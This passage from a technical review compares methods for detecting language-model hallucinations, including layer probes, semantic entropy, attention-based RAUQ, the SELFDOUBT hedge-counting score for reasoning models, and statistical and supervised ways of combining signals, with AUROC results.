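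Chauhan then looked in Llama's internal layers for a signal that was missing from its output. A probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.43 on SelfAware when it used the last layer, and 0.63 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.72) when it used layer 8. Heo and colleagues also found middle layers the most informative, so an engineer fitting a probe for unfamiliar questions should probably not use only the last layer.

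### Contradicting the text in the prompt

Semantic entropy does much better when a question is about something that doesn't exist. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested six open models for two kinds of hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations here are answers that the model's training doesn't support, and intrinsic ones are answers that conflict with the prompt. To test for extrinsic hallucinations, they asked precise questions about Wikipedia articles and requested details about invented entities. To test for intrinsic ones, they used passages that conflicted with known facts, contradicted themselves or lacked the answer.

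On the extrinsic tests, semantic entropy was the best signal. A model that has to make up details about an invented entity tends to make up different ones each time. This fits the human ratings on ALCUNA, where semantic entropy came third. SelfAware's questions concern real subjects, which a model may describe in much the same way each time, and this could be why sampling failed there.

Sampling did poorly on the intrinsic tests. When Qwen2.5-7B was given passages that contradict themselves, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 and perplexity had one of 0.504, where 0.5 is chance. The model seems to pick one of the conflicting statements and stay with it.

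An attention-based score called RAUQ reached 0.709 on the same passages. It starts from an observation by other researchers that, in certain parts of the network, a token pays less attention to the token before it when the answer is going wrong. RAUQ updates its confidence c at each token:

c(t) = α × p(t) + (1 − α) × a(t) × c(t − 1)

Here p is the token's probability, a is its attention weight on the previous token, and α sets the balance between p and the previous token's confidence. If α is 0.5 and both p and the previous token's confidence are 0.9, the new confidence is 0.81 when a is 0.8 and 0.54 when a is 0.2. A likely token can therefore still count as doubtful if its attention to the previous token is weak.

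Hajji and colleagues replaced a with the average attention paid to the prompt, reasoning that a model that ignores the passage is relying on its own memory. This raised the AUROC only from 0.709 to 0.722, so most of the gain comes from the original method. They tuned α on the same benchmarks, which favors the attention scores, but tuning one number seems unlikely to explain a lead of more than 0.2 over perplexity.

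Some of the apparent detection performance again comes from mixing datasets. Mistral 7B's attention scores indicated more uncertainty on questions that couldn't be answered from the passage than on ones that could. Within the unanswerable questions alone, the scores were less useful for separating good replies from bad ones.

### Which signal suits which error

The next table combines these results with those on ensembles, probes and distances from earlier sections. None of the studies that sort errors by type tests the distance from familiar prompts, so the distance column is mostly inferred from how distances work.

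| Type of error | Softmax signal | Repeated answers | Distance | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer varies, low probability | Often works | Works well | Only if the prompt is also unusual | Works on questions like its training data |
| Answer varies, high token confidence | Misses it | Works well | Only if the prompt is also unusual | Little direct evidence |
| Answer repeats, low probability | Often works | Misses it | Only if the prompt is also unusual | Little direct evidence |
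| Answer repeats, high probability | Misses it | Misses it | Only if the prompt is also unusual | Partly works |
| Contradicts or goes beyond the given text | Near chance; attention scores do better | Near chance | Little evidence | Works if trained on such cases |
| Answers an unanswerable question | Near chance | Near chance | Little evidence | Weak, and depends on the layer |
| Breaks part of an instruction | Near chance | Unsuitable | Little evidence | Near chance |
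| No error: unfamiliar prompt, good answer | Passes if the model is confident | Passes if the answers agree | False alarm | Hard to predict |

The label "Partly works" is based on the probe that Tan and colleagues tested on self-consistent errors. "Works if trained on such cases" is based on Arteaga and colleagues' tests with unanswerable questions about passages.

An engineer rarely knows beforehand which row a new task will fall into, but the task's format offers some guidance. The main risk for a system that answers from supplied documents is in the fifth row, where sampling more answers wastes money, while the main risk for a system that answers trivia from memory is in the first four.

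### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before their final answer. Sampling ten of these takes a lot of compute, and once the model has settled on an answer in its reasoning, the probability of that answer is weak evidence of whether it is correct. The reasoning text is a new source of evidence for detecting hallucinations.

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count two kinds of phrase in that text. Hedges, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", express doubt, and checking phrases, such as "let me check", show the model acting on it. The main signal is

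hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checking phrases + 1)

A high ratio means the model expressed doubt but didn't follow up on it. Models differ in their vocabulary, so a program builds a separate phrase list for each model from 90 unlabelled reasoning texts. The full SELFDOUBT score combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence, both measured in standard deviations from that model's average.

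Suppose a model's ratio averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its stated confidence averages 85% with a standard deviation of 10 points. An answer with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2, two standard deviations worse than average. Its stated confidence of 90% is half a standard deviation better than average. The score is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the system would treat the answer as doubtful despite the stated 90%.

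Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on 300 BBH questions each and on two other benchmarks. Claude, Grok and Gemini return only a summary of their reasoning, so the program counted phrases in that summary. The table gives AUROCs on BBH. Semantic entropy used ten samples, and the other signals used one.

| Model | SELFDOUBT | Ratio alone | Stated confidence | Confidence and reasoning length | Semantic entropy |
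|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.832 | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.817 | 0.779 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.773 | 0.703 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.799 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.723 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.747 | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.702 | 0.732 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.826 | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.838 | 0.785 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.640 | 0.645 | 0.532 | 0.770 | 0.663 |
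| Average | 0.775 | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.763 | 0.737 |

SELFDOUBT has the best average on BBH and uses about a tenth as much compute as semantic entropy. Over all three benchmarks, its lead over semantic entropy is statistically clear, but its lead over the simpler combination of stated confidence and reasoning length is not. That combination does far better on Gemini, whose reasoning summaries contain few hedges or checks for SELFDOUBT to count. For four of the seven models, counting these phrases adds very little to stated confidence. The study has no softmax baselines because the service that ran most of the models didn't return token probabilities consistently.

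Across the three benchmarks, 25% of answers came with reasoning that contained no hedges, and 96.1% of these were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. The share of hedge-free answers ranged from 1% for Gemini to 53% for Claude. Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 apparent errors among the hedge-free answers and judged only 8 to be real, which would raise accuracy to 99.4%. But the audit could only raise accuracy, because they didn't check the answers marked right and would have missed any that were wrongly marked.

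The pooled 96.1% also combines an easy benchmark with harder ones. If models hedge less on easy benchmarks, part of the result again comes from separating the datasets. BBH has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its tasks differ in difficulty.

The phrase lists seem to carry over well to new tasks. Using lists built from a different reasoning benchmark, MuSR, lowered the average AUROC by less than 0.01 for six of the models and by 0.04 for Gemini. This tests whether the vocabulary transfers, but not whether a threshold would. All the test questions were multiple-choice or had short fixed answers. A developer could also make the signal unreliable by training a model to sound more decisive without changing its accuracy.

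*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) also found stated confidence useful, although it had done poorly in some earlier comparisons. Across three reasoning models and 17 tasks, stated confidence did better than agreement between answers with a moderate number of samples. Combining the two signals with only two samples raised the AUROC by up to 12 points on average, and beat either signal alone even when that signal used many more samples. The signals worked better in mathematics, which is a large part of reasoning models' training, than in science or the humanities. A reasoning model's uncertainty signals may therefore be least informative on the subjects its training covered least.

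### Combining signals by multiple testing

No signal catches every error, so an engineer may want to use several. But flagging every answer that any of them marks as suspect raises the false alarm rate. If four signals each flag 10% of good answers, together they could flag as many as 40%.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli use a rule from statistics to keep the total under control. For each of K signals, they compute the conformal value q described in the section on scoring, which is small when the score is unusually high for a well-answered prompt. They sort the K values from smallest to largest and flag the prompt if, for any position j,

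j-th smallest q ≤ (j/K) × α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

Here α is the permitted false alarm rate and ε is a small safety margin. The sum in the denominator allows for signals that depend on each other, as signals computed from the same answers always do.

With four signals, α = 10% and ε ignored, the four limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Values of 0.02, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 don't trigger a flag, because the only suspicious value, 0.02, is above the first limit. Values of 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.20 do, because the third is below its limit of 0.036. One very strong warning or several moderate ones can thus trigger a flag.

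If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays below α with high probability. The main experiments don't rely on this guarantee. They use 1,000 calibration prompts, fewer than the theory requires, and a multiplier tuned empirically so that the rule flags 10% of good prompts.

The four signals are semantic entropy, a variant of it, the word overlap between sampled answers, and a graph-based estimate of how many meanings those answers contain. The table shows the share of hallucination-prone prompts each signal catches at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

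| Questions and model | Combined | Best single signal | Worst single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 68% | 51% |
| CoQA, Mistral 7B | 57% | 61% | 40% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 87% | 57% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 82% | 85% | 45% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | 86% | 92% | 0% |

The combination rarely beats the best single signal, and only by a small margin when it does, but it protects against choosing a bad one. For Llama 3.1, word overlap was the best signal on CoQA and the worst on TriviaQA, so someone who chose it based on CoQA would have done badly on TriviaQA. On an unfamiliar task, where nobody knows which signal will work, it is reasonable to give up a few points to avoid the worst choice.

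All four signals compare the same sampled answers, however, so combining them doesn't protect against errors that the model repeats consistently. The labels also favour signals that measure how much the answers vary. A question goes into the hallucination group unless at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers are right, so the group includes questions on which half the answers are right, and those answers vary almost by definition.

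Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested a change of data only by pooling CoQA and TriviaQA for calibration. The share of hallucinations caught rose slightly for most models but fell from 82% to 78% for Mistral on TriviaQA. Because they set the false-alarm rate by experiment, this doesn't show whether a fixed threshold would keep false alarms at the intended rate on data from a new source.

### Learning the combination from labelled answers

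With some graded answers, an engineer can train a classifier to combine the signals. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) did this in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* for four Gemini and GPT-4o models on trivia, mathematics, reading, long factual answers and code. The classifier had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, sometimes with as few as 100 graded answers.

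Combining signals often gave only a modest gain over the best single signal. On code, the AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.02, for example from 0.87 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the best single signal was chosen using the test data, which an engineer can't do, so the practical gain is probably larger. Combining only token-probability signals from one answer helped little. Combining only signals from repeated answers worked nearly as well as combining all the signals, which suggests that much of the useful variety comes from comparing those answers in different ways.

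The researchers also trained each combination on one dataset and tested it on another of the same kind, such as two sets of mathematics problems. The combinations still beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 cases, and in 13 of them did as well as a combination trained on the test dataset's own questions. They transferred better than some probes on internal representations, perhaps because a classifier given only a handful of confidence scores has less chance to learn the subject matter. However, every transfer stayed within one domain, and a move from trivia to Boolean expressions would change which errors the model makes and so which signals deserve the most weight.
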